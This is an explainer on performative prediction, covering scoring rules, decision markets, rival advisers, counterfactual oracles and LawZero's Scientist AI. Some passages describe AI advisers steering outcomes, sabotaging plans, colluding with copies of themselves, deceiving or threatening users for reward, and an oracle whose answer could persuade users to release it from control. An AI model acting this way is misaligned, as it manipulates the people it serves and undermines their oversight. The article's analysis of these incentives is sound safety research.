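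The guarantee also covers only accuracy. When several forecasts are self-consistent, the adviser still prefers the highest or the lowest of them. In the bank example, the rule above with a K of 25 pays most for announcing about a 94% chance of a run, which makes the true chance about 92.5%. The forecast is nearly accurate, but announcing it probably ruins the bank. If the user reverses the rule so that the adviser gains from the bank's survival, the best-paid forecast is about 8% and the true chance of a run is about 9%. So the user can choose which outcome the adviser favours, but has to decide beforehand which one is better.

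Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the prediction's error below a certain minimum for a given limit on the adviser's influence. When the influence is small, this minimum is roughly proportional to it.

Geometry helps explain the difference. With two outcomes, a forecast can only move along a line, and the stake needs to grow quickly only along that line. With three, forecasts fill a triangle, and the stake has a direction as well as a size, because the adviser may want more of one outcome at the expense of either of the others. To punish small misreports heavily in every direction, the rule must turn the stake's direction quickly as the forecast changes. But among forecasts that earn the same honest score, the direction can turn through at most one full circle, which limits how steep the penalties can be.

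This matters for ordinary questions, because a forecast of whether inflation will be low, moderate or high already has three outcomes. Scoring it as three separate yes-or-no questions doesn't avoid the theorem if one adviser answers all three and the probabilities must add up to 100%, because the sum of the three scores is itself a proper scoring rule for the whole forecast.

### Paying only for avoidable error

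Under the quadratic rule, the adviser benefits from steering the outcome because doing so reduces the penalty for uncertainty. Boeken and colleagues propose penalizing the adviser only for the forecast's error, (p − f(p))². The adviser would then receive no penalty for uncertainty that remains when the forecast is correct, so it would have no reason to make the world more predictable.

The user can't compute this charge directly, because it depends on f(p), which the user does not know. But the user can estimate it if the same forecast applies to several outcomes. Suppose that the event happens in a share h of n independent cases, all under the forecast p. The estimate is

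(h − p)² − h(1 − h)/(n − 1).

The squared gap between h and p overstates the true error on average, because h varies by chance. The second term subtracts this excess, so with two or more cases the expected charge is exactly (p − f(p))², which is zero for a self-consistent forecast and positive for any other.

With two cases, the estimate simplifies to the product of the two errors. The charge is then (y1 − p)(y2 − p), where y1 and y2 are 1 if the event happened in that case and 0 if it didn't. The table applies this formula to two forecasts from the running example.

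| What happens | Charge for 80% | Chance after announcing 80% | Charge for 70% | Chance after announcing 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event in both cases | 0.04 | 52.6% | 0.09 | 49% |
| Event in one case | −0.16 | 39.9% | −0.21 | 42% |
| Event in neither | 0.64 | 7.6% | 0.49 | 9% |
| Expected charge | 0.0056 | | 0 | |

A negative charge is a bonus. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, announcing 80% beat announcing 70%, but here it costs the adviser 0.0056 on average, the square of its 7.5-point error. The charge in any one round depends mostly on luck. Boeken and colleagues note that this randomness doesn't affect the adviser's best report if the adviser aims only to minimize its average charge.

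A single outcome is not enough, because the formula would divide by zero and no other formula could replace it. When the payment depends on one outcome, the expected payment for a given forecast is linear in the true probability, whereas the squared error is quadratic. Boeken and colleagues prove a related and broader result, that no ordinary scoring rule rewards correct forecasts in performative settings generally, except rules that pay a constant amount. Their method avoids this limit because it uses more information than one forecast and one outcome. For the same reason, it isn't confined to yes-or-no events, and they give a version for continuous quantities.

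The correction requires repeated cases, so it can't be used for many of the performative forecasts that cause concern. A navigation service may show the same forecast on many similar evenings, but a forecast of national inflation or a bank run has only one outcome. The repeated cases must also be independent. If two events always happen or fail together, the product of the errors is the ordinary quadratic penalty, and the adviser again has the full incentive to steer the outcome.

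Boeken and colleagues also assume that all the outcomes come from the same distribution. Without this assumption, an adviser could earn a bonus by hiding differences between events. Suppose it knows that one event has a 90% chance and another has a 50% chance, and announces 70% for both. The expected charge is (0.9 − 0.7) × (0.5 − 0.7), or −0.04, so the adviser gains 0.04 on average. In practice, the user would have to establish that the outcomes share a distribution without relying on the adviser.

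Where these conditions hold, this is the most complete correction of the three. It doesn't require an estimate of the adviser's influence or an auditor who knows the answer, and it removes the preference for extreme forecasts. In a repeated version of the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all have an expected charge of zero. The adviser would no longer gain by choosing 90%, but it wouldn't gain by choosing 10% either.

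### Advisers who can act on the outcome

An adviser may also be able to influence the event by means other than the forecast. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (Wüthrich, York and Parkes, 2023) describes an employee who predicts that a software release will be late and then sabotages it. Under the quadratic rule, an employee who announces a 20% chance of an on-time release scores −0.64 if it is on time and −0.04 if it is late, so the employee has a reason to delay the release whether or not the forecast was honest.

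Traders can already profit in a similar way. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) models traders who bet on an asset's price and then buy or sell the asset to move the price at which the bet settles. They profit whenever the gain on the bet exceeds the cost of the trades. The manipulation takes money from other bettors and makes the asset's price less informative for people who never placed a bet.

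Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, call a payment "principal-aligned" if it never gives an adviser a reason to act against the user's interests, and they work out which proper scoring rules meet this condition. If the user wants a yes-or-no event to happen and the adviser might be able to prevent it, the adviser must earn at least as much when the event happens as when it doesn't, whatever it forecast. The quadratic rule fails this test for every forecast below 50%. The smallest bonus that fixes this is 1, paid when the event happens. An adviser who forecast probability p then earns 2p more if the event happens than if it doesn't, and 2p is never negative. With the bonus, the employee who announced 20% would score 0.36 for an on-time release and −0.04 for a late one.

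The bonus costs more when the user consults several advisers. In a common type of prediction market, each adviser in turn revises the current forecast and earns the new forecast's score minus the old one's. The intermediate scores cancel when the payments are added up, so the total depends only on the first and last forecasts, not on the number of advisers. But an adviser who lowers the forecast for an on-time release from 80% to 60% earns 0.4 more if the release is late than if it is on time. A bonus built into the scoring rule can't remove this incentive to delay the release, because the bonus appears in both scores and cancels. The user has to give each adviser a separate incentive, so the total cost grows with the number of advisers. Shi and colleagues prove that with n advisers, a principal-aligned scheme can cost on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case.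 They found a similar result when the user's preferences are uncertain or the advisers can take only certain actions.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer reach the related conclusion that, in general, an adviser who recommends decisions must not profit from the failure of the user's project.

Removing the motive for sabotage can make the adviser report less honestly. Suppose the event in the running example is the on-time release, and the user adds the bonus of 1. The adviser then gains from anything that makes the release more likely, including an optimistic forecast. Its best report rises from 80% to 100%, although the true chance is then only 77.5%. A user who wanted the release may accept the inflated forecast, but a user who needed a reliable date is worse off than under the plain quadratic rule.

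The other payments differ in how well they prevent sabotage. A flat fee gives the adviser no reason for it, because the fee is the same whatever happens. The exponential rule always pays the adviser more if the event happens. When the user wants that event, the rule discourages sabotage and keeps the report within a point of the truth, though it requires the same extreme payments as before. Paying only for avoidable error can reward sabotage. An adviser who announces 50% for two similar events earns a bonus of 0.25 if exactly one of them happens, so an adviser who could control the events would make one succeed and the other fail.

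### Interests that the payment did not create

All these corrections assume the adviser cares only about its pay. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) points out that this is often false, for example when a company bases its strategy on forecasts from people who have their own reasons to favour one decision.

Wüthrich and colleagues study a city that asks climate scientists about the risk of extreme weather before deciding how much to spend on flood barriers. A scientist with ties to a construction company gains from a high forecast, and one who owns property that a barrier would devalue gains from a low one. They prove that no finite budget can guarantee the decision the city would make if it knew what the scientists really believed, unless the city ignores the forecasts altogether. If the city spends in proportion to the average forecast, the smallest distortion it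 can guarantee is roughly

(γ/β) × (ℓ²/n),

where γ is the total strength of the scientists' outside interests, β is the budget for paying them, ℓ is the amount of spending that each unit of forecast adds, and n is the number of scientists. Doubling the budget halves the distortion, while doubling the city's responsiveness quadruples it. Here additional advisers help, because each one has less effect on the average. Wüthrich and colleagues caution that splitting a fixed budget among more people also gives each of them less reason to make a careful forecast.

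They also design a payment that comes close to this limit by concentrating the rewards for accuracy where the decision is most sensitive to the forecast. In a simulation based on Ugandan loan data, this payment increased the lender's profit. If the outside interest is a bribe, a large enough finite budget can even secure the right decision, because the briber gives up once changing the scientists' reports costs more than the decision is worth to the briber.

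## Forecasting each option and leaving the choice to the user

A user who cannot find a payment that prevents steering can ask for a conditional forecast, which is a set of forecasts with one for each action the user might take. For example, officials can ask how likely an epidemic outbreak is if they impose social distancing and how likely it is if they do not, instead of asking for a single probability.

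A forecast usually changes an outcome because someone reads it and acts differently. If the adviser has already forecast the result of every action, the user's response determines which forecast applies but can't make any of them wrong. The adviser also doesn't need to know how the user will react, whereas Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster had to know this exactly. The user, not the adviser, decides which outcome to aim for.

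In the epidemic example, the adviser can correctly give a conditional forecast of a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it, even though no single probability was correct. Officials read both numbers and impose distancing, and no outbreak follows, as forecast. Boeken and colleagues note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, already forecasts this way when it gives future temperatures for several air-pollution scenarios.

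### When conditioning removes the circularity

Boeken and colleagues state the exact condition using a causal diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Once the user's action is known, the forecast must provide no further information about the outcome. This is true if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The correct forecast for each action is then the same whatever the adviser announces. If a diagram violates the condition, at least one situation that fits the diagram has no correct forecast.

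The requirement about hidden factors is easy to overlook. Suppose officials have private laboratory results showing whether a new strain is mild or severe, and each is equally likely. With distancing, the chance of an outbreak is 10% for a mild strain and 40% for a severe one. If the forecast is alarming, officials impose distancing whatever the results, and outbreaks follow distancing 25% of the time. If the forecast is reassuring, they impose distancing only when the strain is severe, and outbreaks follow distancing 40% of the time. So the correct forecast for distancing again depends on which forecast the adviser gives. The adviser can avoid this by forecasting each combination of action and laboratory result separately, but only if it knows that the results matter.

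The user may also describe the actions too coarsely. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson imagines a diner who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without specifying a dish. The adviser's prediction that the diner will not enjoy the meal can lead the diner to order something cheap, which helps make the prediction true. A forecast for each dish would remove this influence, but the list would be much longer.

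The condition also fails if the forecast reaches people other than the user. If newspapers report that an outbreak is certain without distancing, many people will stay at home anyway, and the outbreak is no longer certain. Officials could prevent this by keeping the forecast confidential. Confidentiality doesn't help in the bank example, because the forecast is for the depositors, whose choices cause the run. An adviser could forecast the bank's fate for every possible level of withdrawals, but depositors already know that a bank fails if they all withdraw their money, and they want to know what the others will do.

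### Lying about the option that nobody tries

Conditioning can guarantee that a correct forecast exists, but it doesn't give the adviser a reason to announce it. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this with an example in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), which Boeken and colleagues adapt to the quadratic rule. A project has a 50% chance of success under plan A and a 25% chance under plan B, and the user adopts whichever plan has the higher forecast. If the adviser reports both numbers honestly, the user adopts plan A and the adviser's expected score is −0.25. If the adviser instead reports 20% for plan A and the accurate 25% for plan B, the user adopts plan B. The adviser's expected score rises to about −0.19, while the project's chance of success falls by half.

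Nobody discovers the lie, because the user never tries plan A. An auditor who compared the adviser's forecasts with the results would find that the adviser was right about every plan the user adopted.

The adviser gains because plan B's result is more predictable, and it may steer the user away from a much better plan to improve its score slightly. If plan A has a 90% chance of success and plan B has a 5% chance, the adviser can report 4% for plan A so that plan B looks better. If the user then chooses plan B, the adviser's expected score rises from −0.09 to about −0.05.

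In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the chance of death is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the adviser gives a single forecast, the highest-scoring one is exactly 70%, which is just low enough for the unit to withhold the extra care. If the adviser gives a forecast for each option, it scores highest by reporting 90% without extra care and an even higher figure with it, so the care looks harmful and the unit again withholds it.

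Suppose that one adviser forecasts the result of every action and the user always takes the one that looks best. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can then guarantee both that the user takes the action that is actually best and that the adviser forecasts its result honestly. For a project that can only succeed or fail, this is because symmetric, strictly proper rules reward predictability, so the adviser prefers a plan that will probably fail to one with an even chance of success.

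Symmetric rules are attractive because users don't have to say in advance which outcomes they prefer. The theorem also assumes a single adviser and a user who always takes the action that looks best. Each remedy below drops one of these assumptions.

### Choosing at random

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. They work like the prediction markets described earlier, but with a separate forecast for each action. The user chooses an action based on the final forecasts, and the market cancels all bets on the other actions.

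*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes how an adviser can profit from a false forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind energy, and the current forecasts give solar a 67% chance of profit and wind 40%. The last adviser in the market agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 33%. If the adviser reports both beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind, and the adviser earns nothing because it did not improve the wind forecast. If the adviser reports 33% for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance of profit, the company invests in solar, and the adviser expects to earn money for correcting the solar forecast.

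Their remedy is for the user to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide the adviser's score by the probability of choosing that action. Suppose the user adopts the better-looking of plans A and B with 95% probability. The other plan is chosen only one time in twenty, but its score then counts twenty times as much. On average, the adviser receives the sum of its scores on both plans, whichever plan is more likely to be chosen. An honest adviser expects −0.25 for plan A and −0.1875 for plan B, or −0.4375 in total. Reporting 20% for plan A makes plan B the likely choice, but it lowers the expected total by 0.09, the square of the 30-point error.

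Chen and colleagues compare the user to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that some questions are more likely to be marked, they neglect the others. They have a reason to work equally hard on every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives proportionally more weight to the questions less likely to be marked.

The remedy fails if any action has no chance of being chosen. If two advisers' beliefs differ only about an action that the user will never take, any given report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't honestly state both advisers' beliefs.

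The main drawback is that the user must sometimes take an action it believes to be bad. If the hospital withheld extra care from a random 1% of the patients in Hudson's example, it would cause about 7 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. It could use a smaller probability, but payments would then vary more, because a score on an action with a 0.1% chance is multiplied by 1,000. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that shifts the financial risk from the market's organiser to a third party, but this doesn't help the patients who miss out on care.

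Advisers must believe that the user might take any of the actions, though the user doesn't have to fix the probabilities in advance. An adviser who is sure that the hospital would never withhold care has no reason to be honest about what would happen if it did. Hudson doubts that people can commit to terrible actions, or know exactly how likely they are to take them.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) applies the same payment to software agents that learn while advising on a choice. Hudson objects that such a system needs more training data as the probability of an action gets smaller.

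The correction from the previous section, charging the adviser only for avoidable error, also applies to conditional forecasts. It doesn't require the user to choose at random, but it does require at least two independent cases for each action the user takes. The correction removes the reward for lying about plan A but doesn't penalize the lie. The honest report and the lie both have an expected charge of zero, so the adviser has no reason to prefer either.

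### Paying a share of the benefit

A user who is willing to say which outcomes are good can always take the action that looks best. An earlier example added a bonus of 1 for success to the quadratic rule, which gives an honest adviser an average score of q². The adviser then scores 0.25 on average by reporting honestly on plans A and B, and at most 0.0625 by leading the user to plan B. Its average score is highest when the user adopts the better plan and the adviser has forecast that plan's result accurately.

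Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment scheme that secures honest recommendations gives or sells the adviser shares in the user's project. In the simplest version, which Chen and colleagues also suggest, the adviser recommends an action and receives a fixed percentage of the profit.

Selling shares at rising prices also reveals how much profit the adviser expects. Suppose each share pays $1 if the project succeeds, and the user offers 100 shares at prices from 1 cent to $1. If the adviser recommends plan A, it buys shares until the price reaches 50 cents and expects a profit of about $12. If it recommends plan B, it stops at 25 cents and expects about $3. The adviser therefore recommends plan A, and the number of shares it buys reveals its estimate of the plan's chance of success.

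This method can't ensure an accurate, detailed forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from edge cases, a payment that secures honest recommendations can strictly reward honesty only about the recommended action's expected benefit. If a project can only succeed or fail, the user can work out the whole forecast from that number. But a drug that helps every patient a little may have the same expected benefit as one that cures most patients and kills a few, and the payment gives the adviser no reason to report the risk of death accurately.

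Any extra reward for accurate detail would favour actions whose outcomes are easy to predict in detail. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, the best action leads to any of several outcomes with equal probability, while another action always leads to the same bad outcome. With ten possible outcomes, their version of the quadratic rule gives an honest forecast an average score of 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the other.

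The user must also put a value on what happens. Hudson objects that people find it hard to specify their preferences. This is less serious than it sounds, because the user only has to rate the outcome that occurs, and can do so afterwards. Hudson also objects that some outcomes might change what the user wants or can report. An AI system rewarded according to the user's reported satisfaction might gain by deceiving or threatening the user, and rating the outcome afterwards does not remove that risk.

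It is also unclear how large the adviser's share should be. If the payment is too small, the adviser has no reason to investigate, and if it is too large, the user wastes money. In *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a user who never learns what information the experts could have obtained or at what cost. They derive the payment scheme that minimises this user's worst-case loss compared with an ideal arrangement.

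A user with two advisers can get a detailed forecast by dividing the work. One adviser recommends an action in return for a share of the benefit. After the user has committed to that action, the other forecasts its outcome and receives an ordinary quadratic or logarithmic score. By then the forecast can't change the action, so the second adviser can't gain by steering the choice.

Boeken and colleagues get a detailed forecast from a single adviser, but the user must know a minimum gap in value between actions. If the expected benefits of any two actions differ by more than Δ, the user can pay

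benefit + Δ × accuracy score,

where the benefit and the accuracy score both lie between 0 and 1. Steering the user to a worse action costs the adviser more than Δ in benefit and gains it at most Δ in accuracy, so it never pays.

This guarantee fails if the user overestimates the gap in expected benefit. Suppose a risky investment returns 0 or 1 with equal probability, while a safe one always returns 0.45, so the gap is 0.05. Under a quadratic scoring rule over the three possible returns, an honest forecast scores 0.75 on average for the risky investment and 1 for the safe one.

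| Δ in the payment | Adviser's pay if the user takes the risky investment | Adviser's pay if the user takes the safe investment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

If the user sets Δ at 0.04, the adviser prefers the risky investment, which has the higher expected return. But if the user wrongly thinks the gap is 0.25, the adviser prefers the safe one. Boeken and colleagues suggest that a user might know the gap for a high-risk, high-reward choice such as a dangerous operation. When two options are almost equally good, Δ must be tiny, which makes the reward for accuracy tiny too.

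### Setting advisers against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and the user who takes the best-looking action, but adds at least one more adviser. Each adviser's payment is

own score − average score of the other advisers,

using any symmetric, strictly proper rule for the action that the user takes. The payments add up to zero, so one adviser's gain is always a loss for the others.

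If two advisers make the same forecasts, neither gains by changing the outcome. Moving the user from plan A to plan B raises both quadratic scores by about 0.06, but subtracting one score from the other cancels the increase. Making the outcome less predictable would lower both scores equally, so neither adviser would gain from that either. An adviser can gain only by being more accurate than the others.

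The user also needs a rule for handling conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main result, the user judges each action by the most favourable forecast from any adviser and takes the action that looks best. The table shows the expected payments when plan A's true chance of success is again 50% and both advisers correctly forecast 25% for plan B.

| Adviser 1 on plan A | Adviser 2 on plan A | Plan adopted | Payment to adviser 1 | Payment to adviser 2 |
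|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 50% | A | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

If both advisers are honest, neither can gain by changing its own report, so their reports form an equilibrium. If both understate plan A, their reports don't form an equilibrium, because either adviser could switch to reporting 50%. The user would then adopt plan A, and that adviser would gain 0.09 at the other's expense.

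Hudson's proof generalises this argument. In any equilibrium, every adviser expects a payment of zero. With two advisers, this follows because each can guarantee itself zero by copying the other, and the payments add up to zero. So if an adviser could expect more than zero by changing its report, the reports would not be an equilibrium.

The proof then covers two kinds of lie that could mislead the user. If an adviser overstates the result of a bad action and the user takes it, another adviser can forecast that result honestly. The user still relies on the more favourable forecast, so the choice does not change, and the honest adviser gains. If an adviser understates the result of the best action, another can forecast it honestly. The user then takes that action, and the honest adviser gains again. Neither lie can therefore be part of an equilibrium. In every equilibrium, the user takes the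 best action and all advisers forecast its result honestly.

If the user didn't judge each action by its most favourable forecast, one adviser could block a good plan by predicting disaster, and nobody would ever test the plan. But a user may not want to ignore the other forecasts. Hudson shows that with two advisers, a user who maximises expected benefit can act on the average forecast instead. With three or more, one honest adviser may not be able to outweigh the rest.

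Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule that secures honest forecasts and the best choice for every consistent set of user preferences must use this payment, apart from an extra amount that depends only on the other advisers' forecasts. A developer who trains two systems separately for accuracy therefore does not get this protection, because each system would still score better if the user chose the more predictable plan.

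The basic version gives advisers little reason to be accurate about actions the user does not take, but it can discourage extreme lies. Suppose an adviser claims that plan B has no chance of success when its true chance is 25%. A rival could exploit this by forecasting slightly more than 50% for plan B, so that the user adopts it. Under the logarithmic rule, the rival gains enormously, because the first adviser's penalty is infinite if plan B succeeds. Under the quadratic rule, the rival gains nothing, because its forecast is more than 25 points too high and the first adviser's is 25 points too low.

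If the user wants reliable forecasts for several actions, it can choose among them at random. Unlike a decision market, this method needs to include only actions the user would be willing to take if it knew the truth, so the hospital would not have to withhold care from anyone. The user could instead always take an action on which the advisers disagree, if there is one. In theory, this makes honesty about every action the only equilibrium, but with real advisers a tiny difference of opinion could lead the user to a terrible choice.

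### Searching a long list of actions

The diner who wants a forecast for every dish may face a long list. Hudson shows that the user can divide the list in half and ask, for each half, what will happen if the final choice comes from it. The user keeps the half with the better forecast and repeats the process. Each forecast assumes that later rounds will find the best action in that half, so honest forecasts never lead the user to discard the best action overall. A thousand actions require about 10 comparisons, and a million about 20. The diner could choose a cuisine first, then a restaurant, then a dish.

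The user can also take a shortcut by asking one adviser to predict which action the user will choose, then comparing that action with all the others as a group. If the prediction is correct, a single comparison is enough.

### Different information and collusion

Hudson's theorems assume that all advisers know the true probabilities. If one adviser knows more than another, it can again have an incentive to steer the user's choice. Suppose adviser 1 knows that plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%, while adviser 2 mistakenly forecasts 40% and 45%. If adviser 1 is honest, the user adopts plan A, and adviser 1 expects to gain 0.01 because its rival is wrong by 10 points. If adviser 1 instead reports 20% for plan A, the user relies on adviser 2's forecasts and adopts plan B. Adviser 1 then expects to gain 0.04, because its rival is wrong about plan B by 20 points. The better-informed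 adviser therefore steers towards the plan its rival forecasts least accurately, rather than towards the most predictable outcome.

Hudson considers this less worrying when both forecasts come from the same AI model, and small training experiments with slightly different forecasts did not produce dishonesty. But the proof assumes that each adviser treats the other's report as fixed, which may not hold for two copies of a model. If one copy expects the other to reason exactly as it does, it will expect both to make the same report and score zero whether or not the report is true, so it has no incentive to be honest.

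Similarly, advisers who collude can't change their combined payment by lying, because it is always zero. If both understate plan A, the user loses half the project's chance of success and the advisers lose nothing. Any outside reason to prefer plan B, however small, would therefore make the agreement worthwhile. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* points out that earlier work on decision markets assumes advisers have no outside reason to prefer one option. The main obstacle to collusion is that either adviser could gain 0.09 by breaking the agreement, but this may not deter advisers who work together repeatedly and can punish each other later.

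Coordination can also help the user. When three or more advisers report and the user averages their forecasts, one honest adviser may not be able to correct the others. Hudson proves that the user still gets the best action if groups of advisers can change their reports together, because all the others can then correct a liar and raise their own scores by doing so. The result assumes that the groups care only about their scores.

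Competition also doesn't remove the motive for sabotage. Two advisers who make the same forecast earn zero whether the plan succeeds or fails. But an adviser who can secretly make plan A fail could forecast a 0% chance of success while its rival honestly forecasts 50%. The user would rely on the more favourable forecast and adopt plan A. The saboteur would then make it fail and gain 0.25.

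## Training a predictor that gains nothing from its influence

The saboteur who forecasts that plan A will fail, and then makes it fail, does so for a higher score. Payment schemes assume that advisers have this motive and try to use it for the user's benefit. Each scheme leaves some problem unsolved, such as collusion, sabotage or an outside interest, and a more capable adviser is more likely to exploit it. The developer of an AI adviser also controls how it is trained, and can try to produce one that has no stake in the effects of its forecasts.

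LawZero, a research organisation whose scientific director is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, pursues this approach. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, compares the intended system to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) argues that a system can predict what people will do and what effects an announcement will have without choosing its forecasts to achieve anything.

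LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that an AI adviser's stake in outcomes comes from its training, because developers who train assistants to please people also train them to care about the effects of their outputs. On this view, if training never rewards a system for those effects, the system has no reason to steer outcomes. The user would then not have to measure how strongly people react, rank the possible outcomes, act at random or hire rival advisers.

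### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes the counterfactual oracle, an adviser that still seeks a high score but is scored only when its answer can't influence anything.

1. The user asks a question whose answer a program can check later, such as whether inflation will be high next year.
2. The system answers, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer.
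3. Usually the draw lets the answer through. The operator shuts the system down with a reward of zero, and only then reads the answer.
4. Occasionally the draw hides the answer from everyone. A program stores it, waits for the outcome and scores the system with a strictly proper rule.

The outcome can't depend on an answer that nobody reads, so in the scored cases a strictly proper scoring rule again gives the system its best expected score for reporting its true estimate. That estimate is the event's probability given that the answer stays hidden, which is roughly the baseline probability.

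In the inflation example, an adviser who always received a quadratic score did best by announcing 0%. The table shows the adviser's incentives if the draw instead hides one answer in a hundred and only hidden answers are scored.

| Forecast | Expected score if hidden | Expected reward overall | Chance of high inflation if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | −0.0020 | 20% |
| 20% | −0.16 | −0.0016 | 30% |
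| 40% | −0.20 | −0.0020 | 40% |

The best report is now the baseline of 20%. The reward doesn't depend on what happens after publication, so the system gains nothing by influencing it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume a worst case in which the system is arbitrarily intelligent and some answer would persuade its users to release it from their control. Even then, the system gains nothing by giving that answer, because its episode ends before anyone reads the answer. This holds only if the system seeks reward from the current question alone and can't manipulate the program that scores its answers.

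They tested the design with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people saw it, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would otherwise have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. The network learned only from cases where the forecast stayed hidden, and its error in those cases fell to zero. Its error in the published cases did not, because publishing the forecast raised each company's earnings above it, except for the company that earned nothing. For the company in the example, only a forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after publication.

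### What the hidden answers cost

The system learns only from the answers that the draw hides, and users don't get to see those answers. If the draw hides 1% of answers, a developer who needs 10,000 scored forecasts must ask a million questions. At that rate, a yearly inflation forecast would produce one scored case per century on average. Hiding more answers speeds up learning but leaves users without a forecast more often.

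The user must also do without the oracle's answer when it is hidden, even if the question is important. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against then putting the same question to a second oracle. The first oracle could foresee this and predict what happens when people read the second oracle's answer, so its forecast would again take the influence of forecasts into account. The same problem arises if several organisations run such oracles and hide answers at different times, because each oracle would then learn from outcomes that the others' forecasts had affected.

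The scored cases must also provide the information the user wants. A question about whether a treatment works is useful only if doctors try the treatment when the answer stays hidden. If officials respond to a hidden epidemic forecast by imposing distancing as a precaution, the oracle will forecast the course of the epidemic with distancing in place.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the system's model of the world. The system works out what would happen if nobody read its answer, and the user then reads it every time. No answers are lost, but the forecast's accuracy depends on how well the model predicts what happens when an answer goes unread.

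Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a low-bandwidth oracle, which must choose from a short list of answers that its users consider safe. This limits the damage an answer can do, but the oracle still has an incentive to steer outcomes, because people always read its answer and its reward depends on what happens afterward. They advise against using it where naming an unlikely outcome could make that outcome likely.

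### A forecast for a world that did not hear it

Heitzig restates the main objection to counterfactual answers. Anyone who reads a forecast made on the premise "nobody reads this" knows that the premise is false. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, Heitzig argues, the forecast describes a situation that no longer holds. In his numerical version of the startup example, the company has a 40% chance of success if the AI gives no answer, but only about 31% once the founder and her investors read "40%".

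The best reply is that users often want to know what will happen if they do nothing, so that they can prevent it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* points out that a warning about a future risk should ideally lead people to prevent it, which makes the warning false. In the epidemic example, officials who hear no forecast impose no distancing, so a counterfactual oracle announces that an outbreak is certain. On hearing this, the officials impose distancing and the outbreak doesn't happen. The forecast didn't match what followed, but it gave the officials what they needed, and no self-consistent forecast exists in this case. A counterfactual oracle also has only one forecast to give, so the founder gets 40% instead of whichever of three self-consistent numbers the AI happens to pick.

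This reply is convincing when the person reading the forecast can act on the risk and predict the effect of acting. It is much weaker when many people react at once. A household deciding whether to buy now wants to know how prices will move after everyone has heard the forecast, and it can't learn that from the 20% baseline.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues' first full account of LawZero's Scientist AI design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), relied on the counterfactual approach. It suggested that the system could forecast an election, for example, as if the system did not exist or had no effect on the world. The 2026 version of the design instead forecasts the world in which people have heard the forecast.

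### Treating the outcome as given

A developer can publish every forecast and still remove the incentive to steer. The developer publishes a forecast, records how often the event happens, finds the forecast that would have scored best on those records, publishes it, and repeats. The records already exist when the developer chooses the next forecast, so the choice cannot affect them. This procedure keeps the penalty for misreporting in the earlier formula for how the expected score changes, but drops the gain from moving the outcome.

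Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the procedure repeated risk minimisation and call a forecast performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is self-consistent.

The drift example with a baseline of 70% and an α of 0.25 shows how this differs from maximising the score. The forecast with the highest expected score in that example was 80%. Suppose a developer starts from that forecast and retrains, with enough cases in each round to measure the event's frequency precisely.

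| Round | Forecast | Resulting probability | Error | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.0% | 72.5% | 7.5 points | −0.2050 |
| 1 | 72.5% | 70.6% | 1.9 points | −0.2078 |
| 2 | 70.6% | 70.2% | 0.5 points | −0.2094 |
| 3 | 70.2% | 70.0% | 0.1 points | −0.2098 |

Each round of retraining cuts the error to a quarter of its previous size and lowers the expected score, which falls towards −0.21. A system that maximised its score through its own influence would keep forecasting 80%. Retraining moves the forecast away from 80% because it never compares the outcomes that different forecasts would cause.

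Kehrenberg and colleagues give three conditions that together guarantee convergence to a single stable point. The loss, which training minimises, must curve upwards at a rate of at least γ. Its slope must change at a rate of at most β. The outcomes' sensitivity to the forecast must be below γ/β. For the quadratic rule, γ equals β, so the probability must move by less than one point for each point the forecast moves. When all three conditions hold, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor in every round.

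If a condition fails, retraining may never settle. In the epidemic example, a forecast of 0% makes an outbreak certain, so the next forecast is 100%, which prevents the outbreak, and the cycle repeats forever. In an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a similar example in which the system alternates between 1 and 0, although a constant ½ would have the lowest loss.

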